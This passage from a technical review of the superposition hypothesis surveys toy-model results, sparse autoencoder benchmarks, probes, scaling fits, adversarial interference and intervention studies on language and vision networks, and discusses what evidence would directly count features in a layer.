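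With more features, sharing still requires a kurtosis $\kappa$ above 3. Above that threshold, the most important features get their own dimensions, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and the least important are not represented. If $\theta$ is the importance at which a feature gets a whole dimension, features with importance between $2\theta/(\kappa-1)$ and $\theta$ share. At a kurtosis of 17.4, which Huang and Mumford measured for differences between adjacent pixels, sharing would extend down to about an eighth of $\theta$.

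So kurtosis, the statistic that marks natural images, also governs superposition, at least in this model. But a feature can have kurtosis above 3 and still be active too often for most people to call it sparse. If a feature is active with probability $p$, and uniformly distributed on an interval centered at zero when active, its kurtosis is $9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 if the feature is active less than 60% of the time.

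The threshold also depends on the features being independent. The Gaussian scale mixture, in which one random contrast multiplies every value in a patch, also has high kurtosis. Repeating the calculation for features that share such a multiplier gives interference the same weight as a feature's own error, whatever the kurtosis, plus a term that depends only on the sum of the features' own errors. Putting several features in the same dimension then never does better than giving each its own. Heavy tails therefore favor superposition here only if they come from features that are active at different times, which kurtosis alone can't establish.

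Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother function of similar shape. These networks showed the same general pattern, with all-or-nothing allocation at mild sparsity and sharing at higher sparsity, but the exact value of 3 is specific to the squaring neurons.

### Wider layers and longer training

The early experiments mostly used a few dozen dimensions or fewer. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained Elhage and colleagues' model on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at a time. All features were equally important and equally frequent, yet in narrow layers they split into two groups: some had directions of substantial length, and the rest had directions of almost zero length. These narrow layers still represented more features than they had dimensions. Wider layers represented more features until, at a critical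 width, all 10,000 had directions.

The critical width grows in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$, the same form as the width that basis pursuit needs to recover $k$ active features out of $n$. Here, omitting a feature adds the same loss at any width, while including it causes interference that shrinks as the layer widens. Below the critical width, including every feature adds more loss than it removes. When some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones get directions first, and the layer has to be wider to represent every feature.

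If real layers behave this way, some properties that would be useful to a network may have no direction in it, so no dictionary could find them.

Training time also affects how much superposition appears. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the 2022 experiments with several random starts and added a control with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so that no feature needed to share a dimension. When each feature was zero 99% of the time, about 82% of them still appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training examples, so their directions take longer to separate. Language models presumably have many rare features, so some of the overlap among them could also come from unfinished training.

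Bal also trained more crowded networks, with 40, 80 and 160 features in 20 dimensions. Features still shared dimensions, and at 80% zeros or more, none had a dimension to itself. At the extreme of 160 features and 99% zeros, every feature had a long direction but a capacity of only about 0.08. Each feature overlapped slightly with many others, and the pairs and small polygons of the earlier experiments did not appear.

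### Correlated features

Independent features simplify experiments but are unlikely in practice. Elhage and colleagues tested features that are always active together. Their networks represented these features in perpendicular directions when there was room and in neighboring directions when there was not. With still less room, the networks merged the features into a single direction representing their sum.

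Prieto and colleagues took the correlations from real text. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions, and recorded which appeared in each stretch of text. Each word is a feature with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. They then trained the same kind of ReLU network to compress these lists into a few hundred dimensions and reconstruct them.

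Correlation makes some interference useful. "December" often appears near "Christmas", so if their directions point in similar ways, the presence of "December" raises the network's estimate for "Christmas", which is usually right. In a linear network whose features vary together so strongly that $m$ dimensions capture all their variation, the interference on feature $i$ is exactly

$$(1 - \|w_i\|^2)\,f_i$$

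If a feature's own direction supplies 30% of its value, the other features supply the remaining 70%, so the directions can be shorter. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a squared length of about 1 for each represented feature, while this solution requires a total squared length of only $m$ for all of them. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, and a narrow layer therefore both favor this solution.

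The words for the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighboring months tend to appear in the same texts. None of their directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an $R^2$ near zero when the network saw each word alone, but above 0.5 in real contexts. In a network with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition. That is nearly six recoverable words per dimension, though Prieto and colleagues used a lenient threshold of 0.5 to count a word as recoverable.

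These results weaken the usual link between superposition and sparsity. Linear superposition depends on features varying together, and features that are often active can also vary together. Overlapping directions in a real network, even with accurate readouts, would therefore show that its features are sparse only if the readout needed a nonlinearity.

Features can form a regular geometric shape without superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a clock face. It arranged the numbers in a circle, even though no two of them were correlated in the data, because it represented each number's sine and cosine and used those values in the calculation. Two dimensions can hold these two values without overlap.

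### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, but some neurons still responded to several features. Because the starting weights are random, one neuron may happen to have the largest weights for two unrelated features. A penalty that encourages sparse activity, or noise during training, can then strengthen both connections until the neuron consistently responds to both features. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and observed it in trained ones. They called it incidental polysemanticity because it depends on chance in the starting weights and does not require a shortage of dimensions.

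Sparsity can also have the opposite effect to the one Elhage and colleagues saw. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), neurons became more polysemantic as features became more frequent. Very sparse features allowed networks in which many neurons responded to only one feature, but finding them required longer training and slower weight decay. So the number of polysemantic neurons is a poor measure of superposition, even when every feature is known.

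### Do small networks compute in superposition?

Restoring a list of features requires only storage, but language models also compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues suggested that models could do this in superposition too, by sharing neurons among many calculations. They trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input. Computing each absolute value separately would take two ReLU neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the inputs were sparse, the trained network shared neurons among them instead.

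Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed a larger example. Their network receives 100 sparse inputs and should apply a ReLU to each, but has only 50 neurons. The obvious solution computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. For inputs uniform between −1 and 1, each ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

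The doubt was justified. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network adds a copy of its input to its output, and this copy passes through 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Since the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, each input leaks slightly into the others. The neurons were therefore being trained to produce

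$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ corrects the leaks. They could reduce the loss by working on $Mx$ without computing any more of the ReLU functions accurately.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by removing $M$, and the advantage disappeared. A network trained with $M$ also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without $M$, so the leaks had not simply helped the network find a better solution to the original task. Replacing $M$ with random matrices gave a similar advantage, which grew with the size of their entries up to a point. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs, and Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reconstruct what the network had learned. Still, the advantage disappears without $M$, so it can't be evidence that 50 neurons compute 100 functions.

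Changing the loss produced better evidence. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the leaks and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of the error instead of its square. With squared error, the network again handled only half the inputs. With the fourth power, it approximated the outputs for all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim had worked on both earlier studies, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own result.

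The fourth power penalizes large errors much more than small ones. Suppose a network can either compute one of two functions perfectly and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, so ignoring one function gives the lower loss. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and about 0.82, so approximating both is better.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does it. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights identify the combination. When they moved the activity caused by one input onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. A simplified version, with the same combinations but only three adjustable numbers, had a loss 1.13 times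 that of the trained network. The solution that ignores half the inputs had a loss about 28 times as large.

This is good evidence that a small network can learn to compute in superposition. However, its outputs are only approximate and systematically too small, because shrinking them also reduces interference on inactive inputs. Whether training produces such a solution depends on the task as well as the loss. Scherlis and colleagues' network shares neurons under ordinary squared error, but it has to compute only one sum accurately, rather than 100 separate outputs. Language models usually learn by maximizing the probability of the next token, so neither result is direct evidence of what they do.

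Researchers also disagree about which tasks can settle the question. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks that learn many logical ANDs, argues that the tasks in two earlier toy-model studies involve largely trivial computation and force the input through a narrower hidden layer. If so, those tasks can't easily distinguish a network that exploits sparsity from one that has only compressed its calculations.

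### Finding known features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also use known features to grade SAEs. The early tests were small and used independent features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a harder test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is built directly as a weighted sum of feature directions, with an average of 34 features active. A few features are common and most are rare. Many belong to hierarchies, in which "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" can't both be active. Features are also correlated across hierarchies.

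They trained five types of SAE on 200 million of these activations, and none recovered the features perfectly. The best latents came from Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct each activation several times using larger and larger parts of the dictionary. This pushes general features into the first part. However, these SAEs reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Another type, based on matching pursuit, picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, which resembles the search in classical sparse coding. It reconstructed the activations well, but by fitting the overlaps between features rather than learning the features.

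A more careful search for latents did not help here, which matters for the comparison with images because the one-pass encoder seems like the obvious weakness of an SAE. Part of the difficulty may be that the dictionaries had 4,096 atoms for four times as many features. A flexible search can then use the available atoms to imitate features that have no atom of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer atoms than the model has features.

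Bal's audit shows the same conflict in a much smaller setting. It began with a toy network that represented 22 of its 32 features in eight dimensions. Bal trained SAEs with 128 atoms on the network's activations and varied how many latents could be active at once. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and some atom's was at least 0.90.

| Latents allowed to be active | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
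|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The only SAE that found every feature had by far the largest reconstruction error. On average, only one or two of the 32 features are active at a time, so SAEs with looser limits could combine atoms that match no feature. Someone choosing among these SAEs by reconstruction error would pick the worst dictionary, and they would have no direct way to notice without knowing the features.

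A latent can match a feature's direction without affecting the network's output. Bal tested for this by removing each matched latent and checking whether the toy network's output changed. Two of the 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE were causally inert, meaning that the matched latent was never active when the feature was present, compared with 17 in a degraded SAE. Some of the latents matched to inert features had almost exactly the right direction.

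Some of the failures come from pairs of features that lie in opposite directions, $w$ and $-w$. One atom matches both features when the sign is ignored, but an SAE's latents can't be negative, so the atom's latent is active for one feature and inactive for the other. Removing the latent therefore has no effect on the second feature. Adding or subtracting the atom directly still changes both features in the output, so a direction can be useful for steering a network even when its latent can't be used to monitor the feature being changed. Better training can't fix this, because it results from how the toy network arranges its features.

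SynthSAEBench and Bal's audit both favor SAEs more than a real network would, because their activations are sums of sparse features. Failure in these tests is therefore strong evidence against a method. Success would carry over to a language model only if the model's activations had the same structure.

### What the experimenter supplies

Before 2022, as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had unambiguously shown a network storing features in superposition. Their toy model and its successors show that such networks exist and that ordinary training can produce them. Four conditions are together sufficient for superposition: sparse features, a layer too narrow to hold them separately, a nonlinear readout, and a loss that rewards keeping each feature.

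In all of these experiments, though, the experimenter supplies the features and trains the network to reproduce them or compute something from each. Prieto and colleagues came closest to realistic data, because the sparsity of words is a property of real text. But they still chose words as the features and trained the network to restore each one. A language model is not given a list of features, and it may form variables that are active on most inputs. When features are dense, even the toy model learns something close to PCA.

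Toy models of superposition predict what a layer will do if its features are sparse. To find out whether a trained language model's features are sparse, researchers have to take measurements in that model, where nobody knows in advance what the features are.

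## Measurements and interventions in trained networks

To show that a trained network uses superposition as the hypothesis describes, researchers need evidence that the network represents features as directions, that those directions overlap, that a decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions, and that the network uses the features it stores. Most studies of trained networks address one or two of these claims.

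### Word senses inside word vectors

The oldest evidence comes from word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. "Tie" therefore has one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum:

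$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{match}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{fasten}}$$

Each vector on the right is the vector that one sense of the word would have had if that sense had its own spelling, and each weight is the fraction of the word's occurrences that use that sense.

They derived this from a model of text in which the topic drifts slowly, so neighboring words reflect the same topic. In that model, a word's vector equals the average of the vectors around it, transformed by a linear map that is the same for every word. The contexts of "tie" are a mixture of clothing, sports and fastening contexts, so the average over all of them is a weighted average of the averages for each sense.

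To test the formula on words with known senses, Arora and colleagues chose random pairs of words and replaced both words in each pair with one invented word. They trained a vector for the invented word and compared it with the formula's prediction. With a thousand pairs and GloVe, a standard embedding method, the average cosine between the trained and predicted vectors was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was 0.77. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions, the number used here, would typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in magnitude, so this is good evidence that the vectors for a word's senses add.

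But this test starts from known sense vectors and predicts the word's vector. To recover senses from a word's vector, Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. They chose 2,000 because runs from different random starts then found largely the same atoms. The atoms for "spring" lay near words for times of year, car suspension, flowers, creeks and weather, though the last one or two atoms for a word were often mistakes.

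They also made a test in which an algorithm had to pick a word's true senses from a list of 20. When it returned four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Non-native English-speaking graduate students did roughly as well. However, the algorithm used the word's original vector as well as the atoms, so its score does not measure how well the atoms alone recover senses.

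Two thousand atoms in 300 dimensions must overlap, but the number of atoms was a setting of the method. A word embedding also averages over all of a word's uses, whereas "tie" usually has only one meaning in any given sentence. The sum therefore describes a stored vocabulary and doesn't show that a network keeps several features active at once or uses them in a computation. Later researchers studied the activations of language models, which change with context and are used in further calculations.

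### Word pairs read from shared neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from activations, and limited each probe to a few neurons. The properties included 21 compound words such as "social security", which a model receives as two tokens although the pair has its own meaning.

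They found neurons in early layers that responded to a compound word but mostly not to either of its parts when paired with other words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Yet the summed activation of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. This works if other phrases rarely activate all three neurons strongly. Suppose each neuron has a value of 1 for "social security" and for a few phrases of its own, and 0 otherwise. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and usually at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold of 2 separates them in most cases.

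Gurnee and colleagues pointed out that word pairs are an especially easy case for superposition. Only one pair can end at any given token, so two of these features are never active in the shared neurons at the same time.

The result may have another explanation. A probe for "living female soccer player" might need three neurons because one represents being alive, another being female and another playing soccer. The neurons would be combining simpler features that don't overlap. Gurnee and colleagues could rule out some alternatives by checking which neurons were active together, but they couldn't rule out this one.

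They called their result the first example of this kind of superposition in a real language model. They acknowledged that conclusive proof would require identifying more features than neurons, which they did not do. They argued instead that models have evidently learned more features than they have neurons. GPT-3, for example, has probably learned more people's names than it has neurons, of which there are roughly 5 million. That is plausible, but those neurons are spread over many layers, and a model could compute facts about a person over several layers without keeping a separate direction for that person in any one of them.

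Later work has mostly moved from probes for chosen properties to dictionaries for whole layers. It has not used these word pairs to count features. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the experiment in 2026, they still thought it had not tested whether there are more recoverable features than dimensions.

### How loss falls with width

Interference should weaken as layers get wider, and researchers can test this without identifying any features other than tokens. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from a toy model in which many directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, so their mean squared overlap is about $1/m$. Doubling the width should then halve the part of the loss that comes from interference.

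If a network instead represents only the most frequent features and ignores the rest, its loss comes from the ignored features, so how quickly the loss falls depends on how common they are. In the toy model, if the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the layer's width. Token frequencies in real text have an exponent near 1, so without much superposition the loss would hardly fall as the layer widened.

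Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is a part of the loss that does not depend on model size and can differ by test text and model family. The fitted exponent $\alpha_m$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. At 0.91, doubling the width cuts the first term by about 47% instead of 50%. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

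The exponent is consistent with strong superposition but can't establish it. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from the processing in the layers. They assume that this part shrinks at a similar rate to explain why the total loss still falls at about the predicted rate. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to $1/m$, though Liu and colleagues argue that these apply under different conditions.

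Their evidence for overlapping directions comes from the output head, the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every token. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the matrix as the feature's direction. As predicted, the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. But with more than 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions, the mean can't be much below $1/m$, and random rows would also give about $1/m$. The measurement therefore shows that token directions are spread fairly evenly, which isn't guaranteed in a trained matrix. It doesn't show what features the middle layers contain, or whether those features outnumber the dimensions there.

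### Why dictionary size is not a feature count

SAEs produce the largest numbers in this field, and readers can easily mistake them for feature counts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on a layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million latents were live, meaning that they were active at least once on a large sample of text. The researchers chose the total of 34 million before training, so it does not measure how many features the model has.

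The number of live latents depends partly on the training method and can vary widely even when the network being studied stays the same. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE with 16 million latents that researchers at OpenAI trained on activations from GPT-4. With measures to revive inactive latents, only 7% were dead, leaving about 15 million live. Without such measures, up to 90% of the latents in a large dictionary could be dead, which would have left as few as 1.6 million live here.

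A live latent also may not correspond to a single feature. A larger dictionary may split one feature among several latents, and a smaller one may merge several features into one latent. The Gemma Scope paper, which describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls an SAE's coefficients latents instead of features. Shi and colleagues do the same because researchers have not yet established that the latents correspond to the model's features.

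Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that depends less on the chosen dictionary size. They first calculate the share $p_i$ of the total activity that belongs to each latent, adding up its values over many inputs. The number of "effective features" is then

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and the degree of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. Four equally active latents give $F = 4$. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6.

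In toy models, where the right answer is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. It also stabilized as the dictionary grew, provided the sparsity penalty was suitable. This makes it more informative than raw dictionary size and useful for comparing networks. But $F$ measures how an SAE divides up an activation, so a value above the number of neurons is not a direct count of recoverable features. In the example with unequal shares, all four latents might be perfectly recoverable, yet $F$ gives less weight to the three rare ones, and rare features are the ones that superposition is supposed to make room for. The formula also doesn't check whether a latent corresponds to anything in the network.

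Comparing two networks gives a different kind of indirect evidence. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two networks that store the same $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, but along unrelated random directions. They showed that standard similarity measures give these networks a score of only about $m/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. Two networks with 10,000 shared features in 1,000 dimensions would score about 0.1. If SAEs recover the shared features, comparing latents instead of activations should raise the score.

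It did so in pretrained vision and language models, a result that Liu, Issa and colleagues describe as "consistent with superposition in real systems". Working backward from the score to find $n$ may give the wrong answer, because the formula assumes that the two networks arrange their features independently, and networks with similar designs and training data may not. An SAE might also make two networks look more alike for reasons other than undoing superposition.

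### Adversarial examples as a test of overlap

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed in their toy models, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes. If overlapping directions cause the same weakness in larger networks, attacks on those networks could provide evidence of overlap.

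Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* how an attacker can exploit interference between features. A network can use negative biases to suppress interference as long as the total stays small, but an attacker can activate many features that all interfere in the same direction. In the earlier example of 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, random interference was typically about 0.11, well below the threshold of 0.5. If an attacker picks 50 features that all push the same way, each with the typical overlap of 1/64, the total is about 0.78, and the network detects a feature that isn't there.

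Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested a case in which they could calculate the best attack. Their network maps an image $x$ linearly to a narrow layer, $h = Ex$, and gives class $i$ the score $w_i \cdot h$. A change $\delta$ to the image changes the lead of class $a$ over class $b$ by

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot E\delta = \left(E^{\top}(w_a - w_b)\right)\cdot \delta$$

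The most effective change of a given length points along $E^{\top}(w_a - w_b)$. This is true for any linear classifier, even one with perpendicular class directions, so the formula alone is not evidence of superposition. But when class directions overlap, an attacker can also shift the balance between $a$ and $b$ by changing parts of the image that belong to a third class.

Shi and colleagues report that, on artificial data, attacks found by following the gradient of the loss had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated best attack. Attacks also transferred between independently trained networks when those networks arranged their classes similarly. The transfer success rate rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into more similar arrangements.

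In the most informative control, the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. The class directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that overlap between the directions creates the weakness in these networks. However, widening the layer also changes its capacity, and this can't be avoided because the original layer has too few dimensions for all the class directions to be perpendicular.

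The evidence is less direct in larger networks. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they narrowed a layer, the pattern of successful attacks matched the interference between classes more closely. Resistance to ordinary image corruption followed the network's accuracy, but resistance to attacks stayed low at every width, so the attacks did not succeed merely because the classifier was worse. Still, the features in this test were the classes themselves, and the researchers created the shortage of dimensions by narrowing the layer. They interpret the results as showing that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in such settings, but leave open whether it is necessary.

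Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples in general. In toy models, vulnerability correlated at about 0.99 with their measure of features per dimension, and training the models to resist attacks lowered that measure. They had no list of features for ResNet18, a widely used image network, but found that an SAE reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error at the same sparsity. This fits their explanation, but the activations of robust networks may be easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

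Bereska and colleagues tested several types of network on three image datasets and found a more complicated pattern. Adversarial training lowered the number of effective features when the task was hard or the network was small. When the task was easier and the network was large enough, it raised the number and made the network more robust. Gorton and Lewis's explanation predicts a reduction in both cases. The disagreement could come from how the two studies measured features, since neither could count them directly. Either way, a vulnerable network could have overlapping directions without having more features than dimensions, and some explanations of adversarial examples do not involve superposition.

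### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the network's activations in three main ways. In ablation, they set part of an activation to zero or to its average and check what goes wrong. In patching, they replace part of the activation for one input with the corresponding part from another. In steering, they add a chosen multiple of a direction to the activation.

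Gurnee and colleagues ablated single neurons that responded to French text. In their smallest model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss on French by 8% but barely changed it on other languages, so the model was using that neuron for French. In the largest model, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%. That model may spread the same information over many neurons, so that even a neuron that detects French very well contributes little on its own.

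Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose tests Shi and colleagues describe, went further by using a whole set of directions. They tested the small language model GPT-2 on sentences in which it has to work out which of two people received something. Earlier work had established which attributes of the sentence matter for this task. For each value of an attribute, they computed a direction by taking the average activation over sentences with that value and subtracting the average over all sentences.

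Makelov and colleagues tested these directions with three interventions. When they rebuilt activations from the directions alone, the model could still do the task, and when they removed the directions, it did worse. Changing two of the directions had much the same effect as patching in the activation from a sentence with different people. SAEs trained on sentences from the task came close to this result, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, though they were also tuned less. The interventions are strong evidence that the model uses directions for these attributes, but the attributes were chosen for one task and were not meant to account for everything in the layer.

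Steering tests the effect of overlap more directly. Adding an amount $\delta$ of atom $d_j$ changes the reading along another atom $d_k$ by $\delta\,(d_j \cdot d_k)$, so editing one feature also changes the readings of others that overlap with it. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce this effect by penalizing overlap between atoms. They trained an SAE with this penalty and 65,536 atoms halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2,304 dimensions in that layer. They then froze the atoms and fine-tuned the language model to work with all its information passing through the SAE.

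They next found 12 latents that stood for men's names and swapped one for another while the model solved arithmetic word problems. Testing 11 replacements for each name on 30 problems gave 3,960 trials. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% of the time with no penalty. The model solved about as many problems in both cases. In one example, replacing the "Mike" latent with one for aquariums led the model to write about Aquaman, and it still reached the right total.

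This supports the view that overlap makes interventions less precise, but the evidence for less spillover is weaker than the evidence for more successful swaps. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original answer survived a swap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest penalty raised this score only from 0.763 to 0.773, and two weaker penalties lowered it. The problems also could not test whether edits spread correctly to whatever depends on the edited feature, because changing a name doesn't change the arithmetic.

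The penalty can't remove all overlap. Even if 65,536 atoms of length 1 were spread as evenly as possible over 2,304 dimensions, their typical overlap would be about 0.02. Miller and colleagues inserted each new name with a strength of 200, which at that overlap would shift the reading along a typical other atom by about 4. They had also fine-tuned the language model to work with their dictionary, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to use these directions but leaves open whether the original model used them.

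### Why successful interventions do not show a surplus

All of these interventions could succeed in a network with no superposition. If a layer had $m$ perpendicular features, researchers could ablate, patch and steer each one without affecting the others. Success therefore supports the claims that features are directions and that the network uses them, but both claims could be true of a network with fewer features than dimensions.

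Testing more directions would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, one for how formal a text is and one for how friendly it is. Steering along a thousand directions in that plane would produce a thousand slightly different mixtures of formality and friendliness, and researchers might name many of them, such as "business letter" or "note to a neighbor". Each direction would have a repeatable effect on the text, but the layer would still hold only two independent features.

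Researchers who study images can avoid this difficulty by rendering a scene. In a dead leaves picture, they place every disk, so they know how many there are. They can change one disk's brightness from 60 to 80, recompute the picture and see which pixels change. They can then check whether a dictionary responds with one latent or many. They can also add disks until a patch contains more causes than pixels, although some causes will then be hidden or too small to recover.

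In a network, researchers can also change an activation and recompute everything that follows, often without error. But they have no independent list of causes. They choose the direction to change from a dictionary or a probe, and the effect of changing it doesn't show whether it is one feature or a mixture. Changing the input is closer to changing a scene, because researchers can replace "Mike" with "Tom" in a sentence and know that only the name is different. Even then, the resulting change in activation may combine many features, such as the name's length, its popularity and the people associated with it.

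### What a direct count would require

To directly count the properties a layer represents, researchers would first list more properties than the layer has dimensions, defining them without using the layer's activations. They would record which properties are present in a large set of inputs, train one decoder to read all of them, and test it on new inputs that combine the properties in new ways. They would also have to exclude properties that follow from one another. For example, a probe that detects French and another that detects text in any other language can both succeed, but they recover the same information.

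Researchers would also need to choose the decoder carefully, because a linear decoder can explain at most $m/n$ of the properties' total variance when they are uncorrelated. Many accurate linear probes could therefore reflect correlations between the properties, and poor linear probes would not rule out superposition.

Such a count is already possible in one simple case. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token its own vector in at most a few thousand dimensions. As long as no two vectors are the same, someone who knows all the vectors can identify a token from its vector. If "this token is *cat*" counts as a feature, the input layer has many more recoverable features than dimensions. But exactly one of these features is active at a time, and the model's designers fixed their number when they chose the vocabulary. The superposition hypothesis is interesting because it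 also applies to later layers, where several learned features can be active at once.

None of these studies provides a direct count of that kind. Arora and colleagues come closest to testing a large number of known features, but their test predicts a merged word's vector from the vectors of its parts and does not recover the parts. The claim that recoverable features outnumber dimensions in the middle layers of language models is still inferred from how much information the models store, how their loss changes with size, and how well large dictionaries fit their activations.

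## Statistical models fitted to network activations

Part of the case for superposition in large models is that big sparse dictionaries reconstruct the models' activations well. This fit should be compared with that of other kinds of model, because sparse coding also reconstructs photographs well, but a Gaussian mixture predicts them better. Researchers can run the same kind of test on activations, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a prior much like the one in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding model.

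### The prior inside a sparse autoencoder

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) applies Olshausen's probabilistic argument to networks and treats an SAE as a quick approximation to the search for the most probable latents.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, wrote out the prior for a whole text. An SAE's training loss adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty $R(a_t)$ for each token $t$. Reading the penalty as a negative log probability gives

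$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(a_t)}$$

This prior is a product with one factor per token, so the latents at different tokens are independent. Every factor has the same form, so the number of active latents has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. If $R$ is the sum of absolute values, each factor is itself a product of Laplacians, one per latent (only the positive half, since these latents can't be negative). A TopK SAE, which keeps the $K$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, has a different prior, in which every set of $K$ latents is equally likely.

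ReLU and TopK SAEs treat tokens as independent, so shuffling all the tokens in the training data would not change their total loss. The image model has the same limitation, because it treats neighboring patches of a photograph as unrelated.

A mismatch here would be evidence against the SAE as a model of activations, but not directly against superposition, which doesn't require independent features. The prior also doesn't force the fitted latents to be independent, and those fitted to photographs were not. But the prior does affect which dictionary is learned. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each SAE design builds in assumptions about how a network arranges concepts, and shows that SAEs can fail to recover concepts that violate those assumptions.

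### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues compared this prior with activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, two open language models. They took the activations at one position in many different texts, scaled each to length 1, and estimated an effective number of dimensions:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{E\left[(x \cdot x')^2\right]}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from two different texts. If the activations are spread equally over $k$ perpendicular directions, the average squared inner product is $1/k$ and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is $k$. The estimate rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in a control that shuffled the positions within each text.

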